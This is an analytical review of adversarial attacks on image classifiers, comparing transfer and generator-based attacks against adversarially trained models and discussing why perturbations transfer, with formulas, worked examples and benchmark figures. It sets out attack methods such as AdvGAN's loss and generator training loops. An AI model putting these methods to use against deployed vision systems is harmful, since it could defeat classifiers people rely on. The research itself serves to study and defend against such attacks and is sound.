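Many papers don't test an adversarially trained model at all. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers on attacks, focusing on work from 2022 onwards, and narrowed them to 20 by quality and relevance. When they compared untargeted attacks with small perturbations, they found only four papers with usable results against defended models on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, which was about a white-box attack called ACG. The best transfer attack on ImageNet, BIA, fooled undefended models 93.48% of the time, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum couldn't say whether it would also be strong against defended models because nobody had reported testing it on them. They argue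 that papers with only undefended targets "bring little to the field".

A paper that tests an attack only on standard models can miss its weakness against robust ones. SSAH, a white-box attack in the survey, fooled undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers 99.96% of the time. On an adversarially trained WideResNet with a clean error of 15.08%, its reported success rate was 21.32%, or 7.3% after the correction. Another white-box attack, A³, scored 46.99% on the same model, or 37.6% after the correction. SSAH had access to the model's weights and gradients, so a poor surrogate can't explain its failure.

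### The "defended" models of the 2017 competition

Some early transfer attacks had high reported success rates against adversarially trained models. The best-known examples come from a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 unpublished photographs, choosing a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 at random for each batch of 100. The attacks could not query the defences.

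MI-FGSM, aimed at a group of eight surrogates, won the untargeted contest with an average success rate of 78.2% over the defences, but it succeeded only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The runner-up, by Sangxia Huang, had nearly the same average, 77.7%, but never fell below 34.1% against any defence. Averages also hid weak results for the defences. The winning defence classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but one attack cut its accuracy to 11.8%.

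Huang also tested his attack on models he had left out of his surrogate group. At 16/255, it fooled two adversarially trained Inception networks on 62.76% and 58.11% of images. Both rates are far higher than any in the benchmark's corrected column, and they made it seem that a good transfer attack could defeat adversarial training.

But the two networks were trained with ensemble adversarial training, in which the training images carry perturbations computed on other, fixed models. The organisers entered a network of this type, an Inception-ResNet, as a baseline defence. It classified 77.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 1.9% under the most effective attack. Its weights were public, and the winning team had included it among their surrogates, so some entrants were in effect making white-box attacks on it. A model that loses nearly all its accuracy under such attacks isn't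 robust at these budgets. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept about half its accuracy under white-box attack, though on the smaller images of CIFAR-10.

Huang's surrogates also gave him an advantage. Two of his seven were adversarially trained Inception-type networks, and one of those had itself gone through ensemble adversarial training. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, another entrant, attacked the first of Huang's two test networks with seven standard surrogates and fooled it on 38.13% of images, also at 16/255. His attack differed from Huang's, so the surrogates may not account for the whole difference. Huang also chose photographs that a standard Inception network classified correctly, without checking that his test networks did too, so his figures may include images that those networks would have misclassified without an attack.

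A later experiment compares ensemble adversarial training with PGD training. Fenaux and Kerschbaum give results for AEG, a transfer attack, on five defended CIFAR-10 models, together with each model's clean error. AEG's reported success rates were between 41.4% and 52.2% on the four models with ensemble adversarial training, and 21.6% on the fifth, a PGD-trained model from Mądry and colleagues. Correcting for clean error reduces the first four rates to between 25% and 43%, and the last to 10%. On undefended models, AEG's corrected rate was about 92%. The experiment included only one PGD-trained model, but AEG's corrected rate was at least two and a half times as high on every model with ensemble adversarial training.

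This difference undermines one of the survey's conclusions. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that AEG's average score over the five defended models, 0.167, was very similar to the averages for two white-box attacks, 0.163 and 0.160. They took this as a sign of strong transfer to defended models. But the white-box attacks were tested on robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, while four of AEG's five targets had the weaker kind of training. On the PGD-trained model alone, AEG scored 0.030, less than a fifth of either white-box average.

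### Weak baselines and mismatched budgets

Designers of a new attack usually present it as an improvement on older ones, so the size of the improvement depends on which older ones they compare it with. Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM. Ten of the 21 listed after it in their results have a lower average success rate. AdaMSI-FGM, for example, averages 39.9%, which is 12 points better than I-FGSM but 13 points worse than VMI-FGSM. Among attacks that transform the image, seven of the 15 listed after DEM, a 2020 method that resizes the image in several ways at once, also have a lower average than DEM. Some of their designers had compared them with gradient-based attacks, which are generally weaker.

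Some of these comparisons unfairly favor VMI-FGSM, which uses more computation because it calculates extra gradients. An attack that needs less computation may be worth having even if it succeeds less often. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report the amount of computation along with the success rate. Against the adversarially trained model, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because VMI-FGSM fooled the model on only 13 more photographs out of 1,000 than AdaMSI-FGM did.

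Wang and colleagues point out two technical choices that can also affect the results. The first is the image format. Some researchers test perturbed images as floating-point numbers, which hold finer gradations than an image file. An attacker who has to upload a picture must save it first, and the rounding may undo part of the perturbation. The second is the choice of pretrained weights. The newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, are more robust than the old ones, so an attack may look better when tested on the same network with the old weights.

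Budgets also often differ between papers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum tried to compare four transfer attacks on ImageNet. BIA had a budget of 10/256, and the transfer version of SSAH had 8/256. They found no stated budget for LGV, and the fourth attack, ATA, could change 1,024 pixels by any amount. The success rates ranged from 19% to 93%, but they can't be used to rank the attacks because the limits were so different.

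Wang and colleagues solved this problem by giving every attack the same perturbation budget, 16/255. But most of an attack's success against a robust model can depend on a budget that large, as LGV's did on the robust ResNet50, and readers can't tell whether it does from the success rate at 16/255 alone.

### Do large budgets and standard targets suit the study of transfer?

The usual test conditions are reasonable for studying why perturbations transfer, or which techniques help them transfer, because such studies need some attacks to succeed. At 4/255 against a robust model, nearly every attack fails, and the differences between attacks are too small to learn much from. Those differences are larger with a large budget and undefended targets. Djilani and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that they don't mean to challenge all earlier work and that many researchers used the best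 test conditions available at the time.

If the argument is right, an attack that does well on standard models should also do comparatively well on robust ones, even if its success rate is much lower. The benchmark's 27 gradient-based attacks rank in almost the same order on VGG-16 as on the adversarially trained model, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship). The clean mistakes don't affect this comparison, because they add about the same amount to every attack's score. Techniques that improve transfer between standard models therefore seem to help against this robust model too, at least at 16/255.

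The agreement is weaker in the results of Djilani and colleagues. For the eleven surrogate-based attacks on their two ResNet50 models, the rank correlation is about 0.66 at 16/255 and about 0.45 at 4/255. Eleven attacks are too few for a precise estimate. Most of the disagreement comes from TI-FGSM, which rises in rank, and at 4/255 also from LGV, which falls.

The usual test conditions are also a narrow basis for explaining transfer. Djilani and colleagues list ten published theories of why perturbations transfer and the models used to test them. Five of the theories had not been tested on a defended model, and three had been tested only on models trained with FGSM. Only two had support from experiments on PGD-trained models. A theory that correctly explains why two standard networks make the same mistakes may not predict what happens when one network is robust.

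Even if published success rates rank attacks correctly, they are a poor guide to the danger to an adversarially trained classifier, which depends much more on how often an attack succeeds than on its rank. With four times the perturbation budget that RobustBench allows, MEF fooled VGG-16 on 95.3% of photographs. It fooled the adversarially trained model on roughly 15% of the photographs that model classified correctly without the attack, if the assumed clean error is about right.

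## How do generator-based attacks work, and why do they fare no better?

Attacks such as I-FGSM and MEF start a new search for every image. A generator-based attack instead trains a neural network, the generator, to produce the perturbations. Training takes many images and many passes through a surrogate, but the attacker does it only once. The generator can then perturb a new image in a single forward pass, without computing a gradient or using the surrogate again.

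These attacks transfer very well between standard models. In the benchmark run by Wang and colleagues, the generator-based attack LTP fooled VGG-16 on 99.8% of photographs, compared with 36.5% for I-FGSM. But on the adversarially trained model, LTP did barely better than I-FGSM.

### How a generator learns

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a simple version of the method. Their generator takes in a picture and returns an array of the same size, which serves as the perturbation. It starts with random weights and improves by repeating five steps:

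1. The generator receives a small batch of training images and outputs a perturbation for each one.
2. The attack shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget, adds it to its image and clips values that fall outside the valid pixel range.
3. The surrogate, whose own weights stay fixed, classifies the perturbed images.
4. The attack computes a loss that is low when the surrogate gets the images wrong.
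5. The attack works out how each of the generator's weights affected that loss, by passing gradients back through the surrogate, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

To enforce the budget in step 2, Poursaeed and his colleagues multiply the whole perturbation by a single factor, while *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) clips each value separately. Suppose the budget is 16/255 and the generator proposes changes of 40, −20 and 5, in units of 1/255. Scaling multiplies all three by 0.4, which gives 16, −8 and 2. Clipping gives 16, −16 and 5, so more values use the full budget.

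PGD and a generator solve related problems. Write $\theta_s$ for the surrogate's weights, $\phi$ for the generator's weights and $G_\phi(x)$ for the perturbation that the generator produces from image $x$. PGD looks for the best perturbation of one image, while training a generator means looking for one set of weights that works well on average:

$$\text{PGD:}\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta_s, x+\delta, y) \qquad\quad \text{Generator:}\;\; \max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\theta_s, x+G_\phi(x), y)\big]$$

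On the surrogate, a generator that stays within the budget can't produce a higher loss on any image than a perfect search of the allowed perturbations would. It can still beat PGD, which is not a perfect search.

The main advantage of generator-based attacks is speed. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that its generator, AdvGAN, perturbed 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and a slower attack that optimizes each image separately took more than three hours. These times exclude training. To attack standard models, Naseer and colleagues trained a generator for ten epochs on about 80,000 paintings, which required about 800,000 forward and backward passes through the surrogate. A ten-step attack could perturb 80,000 images with the same number of passes. A generator therefore saves computation only for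 an attacker with a very large number of images, though it also helps one who needs each perturbation immediately.

### What the generator learns to do

The training loop leaves open exactly what the loss should measure, and this is where the attacks mostly differ. AdvGAN uses three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

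Training adjusts the generator to minimize the total loss. The adversarial term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. The GAN term is low when a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish perturbed images from originals, classifies the generator's images as originals. The hinge term penalizes perturbations whose L2 length exceeds a chosen limit, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the GAN and hinge terms.

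The GAN term seemed to help on MNIST, where the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator. But Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator while training a generator to find a single perturbation for all images.

Xiao and colleagues argued that AdvGAN's discriminator makes the perturbed images more like real ones, and that realistic images are more likely to get past a defence. When they asked online workers to pick the more realistic image from pairs of originals and AdvGAN versions, the workers picked the AdvGAN version 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the perturbations in that test were no larger than 0.01, or about 2.6/255, and people would probably miss most perturbations of that size, whatever attack produced them.

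Naseer and colleagues changed the adversarial term instead. Their "relativistic" loss compares the surrogate's class scores for the perturbed image, $f(x')$, with its scores for the original, $f(x)$:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{CrossEntropy}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the surrogate gives the original image a score of 8 for the correct class and 2 for the wrong one. The perturbation changes these scores to 5 and 3. The surrogate still classifies the image correctly, so cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is only 0.13, and its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has a magnitude of 0.12. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the scores, −3 and +1, which give a loss of 4.02 and a gradient magnitude of 0.98. The generator therefore gets a training signal about eight times as strong from the same image.

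With the new loss, VGG-16 changed its answer on 87.0% of ImageNet pictures, up from 79.2%. The generator was trained on paintings, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The training pictures don't need class labels, because the surrogate's own answer for the original image can serve as $y$.

The surrogate doesn't have to classify the same kind of image as the target. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on comics against ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. At 16/255, the generator's perturbations changed the prediction of VGG-19, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 67.8% of photographs, compared with 33.8% for random noise of the same size.

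LTP trains its generator to push the surrogate's internal features for the perturbed image as far as possible from those for the original image.

In all these attacks the surrogate stays the same while the generator learns. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, let the surrogate learn too. Their attack, AEG, is a contest between a generator $g$ and a classifier $f$:

$$\max_{g}\,\min_{f}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y)\big]$$

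Here $g$ takes an image, its correct class and a random input $z$, and returns a perturbed image within the budget. The classifier learns to label these perturbed images correctly, so the generator has to keep finding perturbations that fool the classifier. The second term keeps the classifier accurate on unaltered images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The first term is close to the adversarial training formula, but with a generator in place of PGD and the order of the maximum and minimum reversed. Bose and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference under certain conditions, such as when the classifiers are linear and the generator can produce any allowed perturbation. In that case, the best generator is the one most effective against the hardest classifier to fool. With two classes, it moves every value by the full budget in directions set by the signs of the classifier's weights,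 much like FGSM, except that this classifier has learned to resist the attack. The proof doesn't cover neural networks of a fixed design, so for those the case for AEG rests on experiments.

TREMBA's generator turns an internal code, a list of numbers, into a perturbation, and the attack uses its queries to search over these codes.

### Results against adversarially trained models

The table gives untargeted success rates from Wang and colleagues' benchmark for seven attacks that they class as generation-based, with I-FGSM for comparison (all figures in %), at a budget of 16/255. The last column removes the mistakes that the adversarially trained model would make without any attack, again assuming that it misclassified 38% of the unaltered photographs.

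| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Adversarially trained, reported | Adversarially trained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic attack | Compares clean and perturbed scores | 97.1 | 99.2 | 42.1 | 6.6 |
| LTP | Separates internal features | 99.6 | 99.8 | 41.1 | 5.0 |
| ADA | Also shifts the surrogate's attention | 71.7 | 89.4 | 38.4 | 0.6 |
| GE-AdvGAN | Edits gradients during training | 68.1 | 90.1 | 41.2 | 5.2 |
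| DiffAttack | Alters the image inside a diffusion model | 92.3 | 51.3 | 45.7 | 12.4 |
| FAP | Perturbs selected frequencies | 87.0 | 68.4 | 41.8 | 6.1 |
| DSVA | Disturbs features of two transformers | 68.0 | 90.3 | 42.5 | 7.3 |
| I-FGSM | No generator | 99.6 | 36.5 | 39.7 | 2.7 |

On VGG-16, LTP fooled the model on 633 more photographs out of 1,000 than I-FGSM did. On the adversarially trained model, the difference was only 14. MEF and GRA, which run a new search for each image, did better than LTP on that model, although LTP beat both on VGG-16.

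DiffAttack had the lowest score of the seven on VGG-16 and the highest on the adversarially trained model. It is also unusual among them because it alters an image's representation inside a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures.

The benchmark's default surrogate is a standard ResNet-50, but Wang and colleagues don't say which surrogate each generator used. ADA, GE-AdvGAN and DSVA all did about 18 to 22 percentage points better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, so they may have used a different surrogate. This makes it risky to read much into the small differences between the attacks.

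In tests by Djilani and colleagues, TREMBA's success rate likewise fell from about 90% to 3.56% when the target was robust. TREMBA also used thousands of network evaluations per image, so it lost the speed that makes generators attractive.

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a public challenge in which researchers attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group. Attackers could change each pixel value by up to 30% of its range (a budget of 0.3). AdvGAN was the strongest black-box entry reported at the time, but the network still classified 92.76% of the digits correctly.

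Xiao and colleagues also trained generators against undefended CIFAR-10 networks and tested the perturbations, limited to 8/255, on defended versions of the same networks. AdvGAN fooled an undefended Wide ResNet 99.3% of the time and the PGD-trained version 20.75% of the time. FGSM fooled the PGD-trained version 14.9% of the time.

Oddly, AdvGAN's success rate was lower on versions with weaker kinds of adversarial training, at 14.26% after FGSM training and 13.94% after ensemble adversarial training. Mistakes on unaltered images could explain this. Mądry and colleagues' own PGD-trained network misclassified 12.7% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack. If the success rates here count any wrong answer, a similar error rate would account for more than half of AdvGAN's 20.75%.

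AEG succeeded roughly twice as often as the best of the older per-image attacks it was compared with, but it still failed at least nine times out of ten. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, AEG's corrected rate was about 10%, and the best of four rival transfer attacks reached about 5%. On the group's MNIST network, AEG raised the error from 0.8% to 5.9%, and the best rival raised it to 3.1%.

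The relativistic attack appears to be an exception. Naseer and colleagues report success rates of 64.8% to 74.6% on three adversarially trained models at 16/255, with a standard Inception network as the surrogate. TI-DIM, the best per-image attack with the same surrogate, reached 37.4% to 47.1%.

All three targets, however, had ensemble adversarial training, which gives much weaker protection than PGD training. The figures also depend heavily on the test setup. On one of these models, the generator trained on paintings had a success rate of 69.3% on a set of 1,000 images. On a different set of 5,000, with the same perturbation budget, a generator trained on paintings raised the model's error by only 33.9 percentage points. The second measure excludes mistakes the model already makes on unaltered images, which probably explains part of the difference.

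### Is the surrogate or the approximation to blame?

There are two plausible reasons why generators do so badly against robust models. A generator learns only from its surrogate's gradients, so it may learn to exploit weaknesses that standard models share and robust models lack. Any transfer attack from a standard surrogate would have this problem. The other possible reason is specific to generators: a single network replaces a separate search on every image, and its perturbations may be too crude for a robust model, which leaves an attacker less room for error.

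Training a generator on the robust target itself removes any mismatch between surrogate and target, which helps to show whether that mismatch or the generator's approximation of a per-image attack is the main obstacle. If it is the approximation, the generator should still do clearly worse than a per-image attack on the same model. Xiao and colleagues ran this test on the public network from the MNIST challenge. Their generator, AdvGAN, cut the network's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% or 93.79% for PGD, depending on the loss, and 91.69% for the slow per-image optimization.

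The generator therefore did better than the per-image attacks, the opposite of what the approximation explanation predicts. But a perfect search can't do worse than a generator, so PGD must have missed some adversarial examples, and a better-tuned version might have beaten AdvGAN. The test also covered only one network, trained on small images of digits. Approximating the best perturbations for ImageNet photographs may be much harder for a single generator.

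Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the generator's design and change the surrogate, as AdvGAN's black-box version does. The attacker first trains a surrogate to match the target's outputs on ordinary images. In the "static" version, the attacker then trains the generator on this surrogate. In the "dynamic" version, the attacker also queries the target with the generator's perturbed images and keeps updating the surrogate to match the outputs.

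On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet, the static version succeeded 10.3% of the time, while the dynamic version, whose surrogate responded to perturbations as the target did, succeeded 78.5% of the time. Both used the same generator design, so this is good evidence that the surrogate matters a great deal, at least for standard targets. Xiao and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for an adversarially trained target.

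The approximation explanation also implies that a better approximation should help against robust models. But Naseer and colleagues found that as they trained their generator longer, it fooled a standard Inception-ResNet more often and an ensemble-adversarially trained version less often. They therefore stopped training early when attacking adversarially trained models.

Their explanation is that the generator gradually settles on the kind of perturbation that the adversarially trained model was already trained on. This makes sense for ensemble adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed on standard models. It is less clear whether the explanation applies to a PGD-trained model, which is trained on perturbations computed on itself.

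Blurring the generator's output had a similar effect. For the generator trained on paintings, it raised the success rate from 64.8–74.6% to 75.9–85.2% on the three adversarially trained models but slightly lowered it on standard ones. Blurring removes fine detail, so some of that detail was probably useful only against standard models. Blurring can't make the generator better at approximating a search on the surrogate, so that doesn't explain the improvement.

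TREMBA's results suggest the same. It optimizes the code separately for each image, using the target's actual outputs, yet it rarely succeeded at 4/255. However, it can only find perturbations that its generator can produce, and a generator trained on standard surrogates may produce few that work on a robust model. The results therefore don't rule out that a more flexible generator would do better.

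The strongest evidence for the approximation explanation comes from Wang and colleagues' benchmark. MEF and GRA used a standard surrogate, as LTP did, but fooled the adversarially trained model about three times as often, so a standard surrogate doesn't by itself limit an attack to LTP's level. However, MEF and GRA differ from LTP in both their objective and how they optimize it. A fairer comparison would train a generator on MEF's objective and check whether it matched MEF's success rate.

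The most direct test would be to train the same generator twice, once on a standard surrogate and once on an adversarially trained one, and try both generators on a third, robust model. Running a per-image attack with each surrogate would show how much of the remaining failure was due to the generator.

AEG comes closest to this, because its classifier learns to resist the generator during training. Bose and colleagues found that adding other forms of adversarial training to the classifier consistently produced the most effective attacks. They suggest that a robust classifier gives the generator a richer signal to learn from. They give no separate figures for this effect, so readers can't tell how much of AEG's advantage over the per-image attacks comes from the more robust classifier rather than the generator.

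More recent generators don't seem to use adversarially trained surrogates. Wang and colleagues describe none of the seven attacks in their 2026 review as using one. DSVA, the last generator in their chronological list, learns from two transformers that were trained without class labels.

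## Why do perturbations made on a standard model miss a robust one?

A longer search or a better generator raises the surrogate's loss further, but an attack succeeds only if the same perturbation also raises the target's loss. For small perturbations, the gradients of the two models are enough to estimate the increase in the target's loss.

### What the two gradients predict

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the estimate by treating the target's loss as a linear function of the pixel values near the image. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the image, and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A perturbation $\delta$ then raises the target's loss by about

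$$\Delta L \approx \delta^\top g$$

The right-hand side is an inner product, which is the change in each pixel value times the target's slope for that value, summed over all pixel values.

An attacker who can't compute $g$ follows $\hat g$ instead. With an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, the best choice on the surrogate is to move the full distance in the direction of $\hat g$, which gives

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\,\cos(\hat g, g)$$

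The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it is negative, the perturbation lowers the target's loss. A white-box attack uses the target's own gradient, so it raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. A transferred perturbation changes the loss by this amount multiplied by the cosine. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so using a surrogate that is very easy to fool doesn't by itself help the attacker.

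The L-infinity case is similar. The attacker moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's slope. The white-box increase is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the target's absolute slopes. Suppose the surrogate has the right sign for pixel values that make up 60% of that sum and the wrong sign for the other 40%. The transferred perturbation then achieves 60% minus 40%, or 20%, of the white-box increase.

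### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues measure three quantities. $S$ is the size of the target's gradient. $R$ is the alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients, measured by their cosine. $V$ is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point across surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. $V$ doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters because an attack increases the surrogate's loss, and some of the maxima it finds may exist only because of the particular examples in the surrogate's training set.

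They tested these quantities on handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST. Their models included linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks, each in one version with strong regularization and one with weak regularization, which penalizes complicated functions during training. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on a different 5,900.

Within each kind of classifier, the strongly regularized version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Strongly regularized models also had a lower $V$ and tended to be better surrogates. Across pairs of models, the better the alignment, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box attack's results. The main findings held in a second experiment, on Android malware detectors.

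None of the target models in these experiments were adversarially trained, so the results support the formula but don't show that it explains the failures against robust models. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing $S$ between different kinds of classifier. Weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. A large gradient matters only relative to how far the model's score has to move before its answer changes.

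Call that distance the margin, $m$. If the loss is simply the negative of the score for the correct answer, as in these experiments, the smallest L2 budgets that fool the target are

$$\epsilon_{\text{white-box}} = \frac{m}{S} \qquad\qquad \epsilon_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{m}{S\,R}$$

A robust model has a large $m/S$. Poor alignment then multiplies this distance by $1/R$ for an attacker who uses a surrogate.

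### A worked example

Suppose each input has 101 values. The first equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and each of the other 100 equals 0.02 times the label. A standard model's score is the sum of all 101 values, while a robust model's score is just the first value. Each model predicts the label from the sign of its score. For an input labelled +1, the standard model's score is 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3, and the robust model's is 1.

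The standard model's gradient has 101 entries of magnitude 1, so its length is √101, or about 10.05. An L2 perturbation of size 3/10.05, or about 0.30, is enough to fool it. The robust model's gradient has length 1, so fooling it takes a perturbation of size 1.0.

If the attacker has a budget of 1.5, a white-box attack can defeat either model. The perturbation computed on the standard model lowers every value by about 0.15. This reduces the standard model's score from 3 to about −12, but the robust model's score only from 1 to 0.85, so the robust model's answer stays correct. A white-box attack on the robust model succeeds because it uses the whole budget on the first value, which lowers the score from 1 to −0.5.

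The table gives the smallest budget at which each perturbation fools each model.

| Perturbation computed on | Fools the standard model at | Fools the robust model at |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.30 | 10.05 |
| Robust model | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A perturbation made on the standard model needs about 34 times the budget to fool the robust model that it needs to fool the standard one. A factor of 3.4 comes from the robust model's larger white-box distance, and a factor of ten comes from the poor alignment (a cosine of about 0.10).

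Mądry and colleagues' test of their CIFAR-10 network is good evidence that alignment matters on real images too. The same attack lowered the network's accuracy far more when it used the network's own gradients than when it used those of a naturally trained copy. The target was the same both times, so its small gradients can't explain the difference.

The example also suggests why attacks that do better on standard models gain so little on robust ones. Suppose training leaves random errors in the standard surrogate's weights, so that each weight is 1 plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate's alignment is then about 0.71 with the error-free standard model and, on average, 0.07 with the robust model. Averaging the gradients of 40 such surrogates, the number of weight sets LGV uses, removes most of the errors and raises the alignments to about 0.99 and 0.10. The attack is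 then almost perfect against the standard model, but with a budget of 1.5 it still lowers the robust model's score by only 0.15. Averaging reduces $V$, but the perturbation still targets what standard models have in common.

### Robust and non-robust features

The example assumes that the standard model relies on many weak signals and that the robust model ignores them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence that something similar happens with real images.

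They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

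A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the worked example with a budget of 0.5, the first value is a robust feature, because an attacker can reduce it only from 1 to 0.5. The other 100 are non-robust, because changing each by 0.05 uses the same budget and reverses all their signs.

Standard training rewards useful features, whether or not they are robust. To find out whether images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only such features could help a model learn the right answer. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, say of a dog, they picked another class, say cat. They perturbed the picture slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat, then changed its label to "cat". To a person, every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled.

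They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. When they picked the new classes at random, it classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they moved every picture of a given class to the same new class, so the visible content of the training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify unaltered pictures.

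In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only the robust features. For each training picture, they took a different, randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained model's last internal layer responded to both pictures in the same way. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Standard training on these pictures produced a classifier with some robustness. When they built the pictures with a standard model instead, the resulting classifier had almost none.

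Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives their classifiers' accuracy (in %) on clean pictures and under a targeted 100-step PGD attack. The robust accuracies would be lower under an untargeted attack.

| Training method and pictures | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
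| Adversarial, original pictures | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |
| Standard, pictures built with a standard model | 81.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Standard, pictures built with a robust model | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |

These results suggest why perturbations transfer between standard models. Two such models trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one will often reverse them in the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the perturbed and relabelled pictures made using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

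Adversarial training penalizes a model for relying on features that an attacker can reverse. A perturbation made on a standard surrogate mostly changes those features, so it should have little effect on a robust model. That last step is an inference, because the five-architecture experiment included only standard models as targets.

### Why training would favour weak features

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which standard training uses fragile features because they improve accuracy. The points in each class are spread around the class average with Gaussian noise. If the noise in each feature is independent, the most accurate classifier weights a feature by its average divided by its variance. A feature with a tiny average can therefore get a large weight if it has little noise.

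The worked example fits this case once it includes noise. If the first value has a noise variance of 1 and each of the other 100 has a variance of 0.02, the best weights are 1/1 for the first value and 0.02/0.02 for the others, so all 101 are equal, as the example assumed. This classifier is right on 95.8% of unaltered inputs, while one that ignores the weak values and reads only the first is right on 84.1%.

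Training against an L2 attacker makes the classifier behave as if every feature had more noise than it does. For a feature with true variance $\sigma^2$, the learned variance is

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. With $\lambda = 1$, chosen only for illustration, the variance of the first value rises from 1 to 2.62, while that of each weak value rises from 0.02 to 1.15. The first value's weight is now 22 times that of each weak one. The robust classifier has turned away from the weak values without ignoring them completely.

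### Adversarial examples without features

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example. Some perturbations exploit a quirk in one network's weights. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs" and look for them by testing each adversarial example on four more networks trained the same way from different random seeds. If the perturbation barely changes the four networks' average output, it is probably a bug.

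In one study, researchers attacked a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. By their loosest criterion, 39.6% of the successful adversarial examples were bugs at a perturbation limit of 3/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. They also used perturbations designed not to transfer to other models to build relabelled training sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues. Classifiers trained on these sets scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary pictures, about the same as guessing, so the perturbations contained almost nothing useful.

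Bugs specific to one model's weights are a poor explanation for why perturbations transfer to standard models more often than to robust ones. A perturbation that exploits such a bug should fail on other standard models too, but the better transfer attacks fool those models most of the time.

The division into robust and non-robust features is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In the table above, the classifier trained on pictures built with a robust model kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, far below the adversarially trained model's 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. According to Crawford and colleagues, it also takes the gap in robustness as a sign that robust features alone are not enough to make a model robust.

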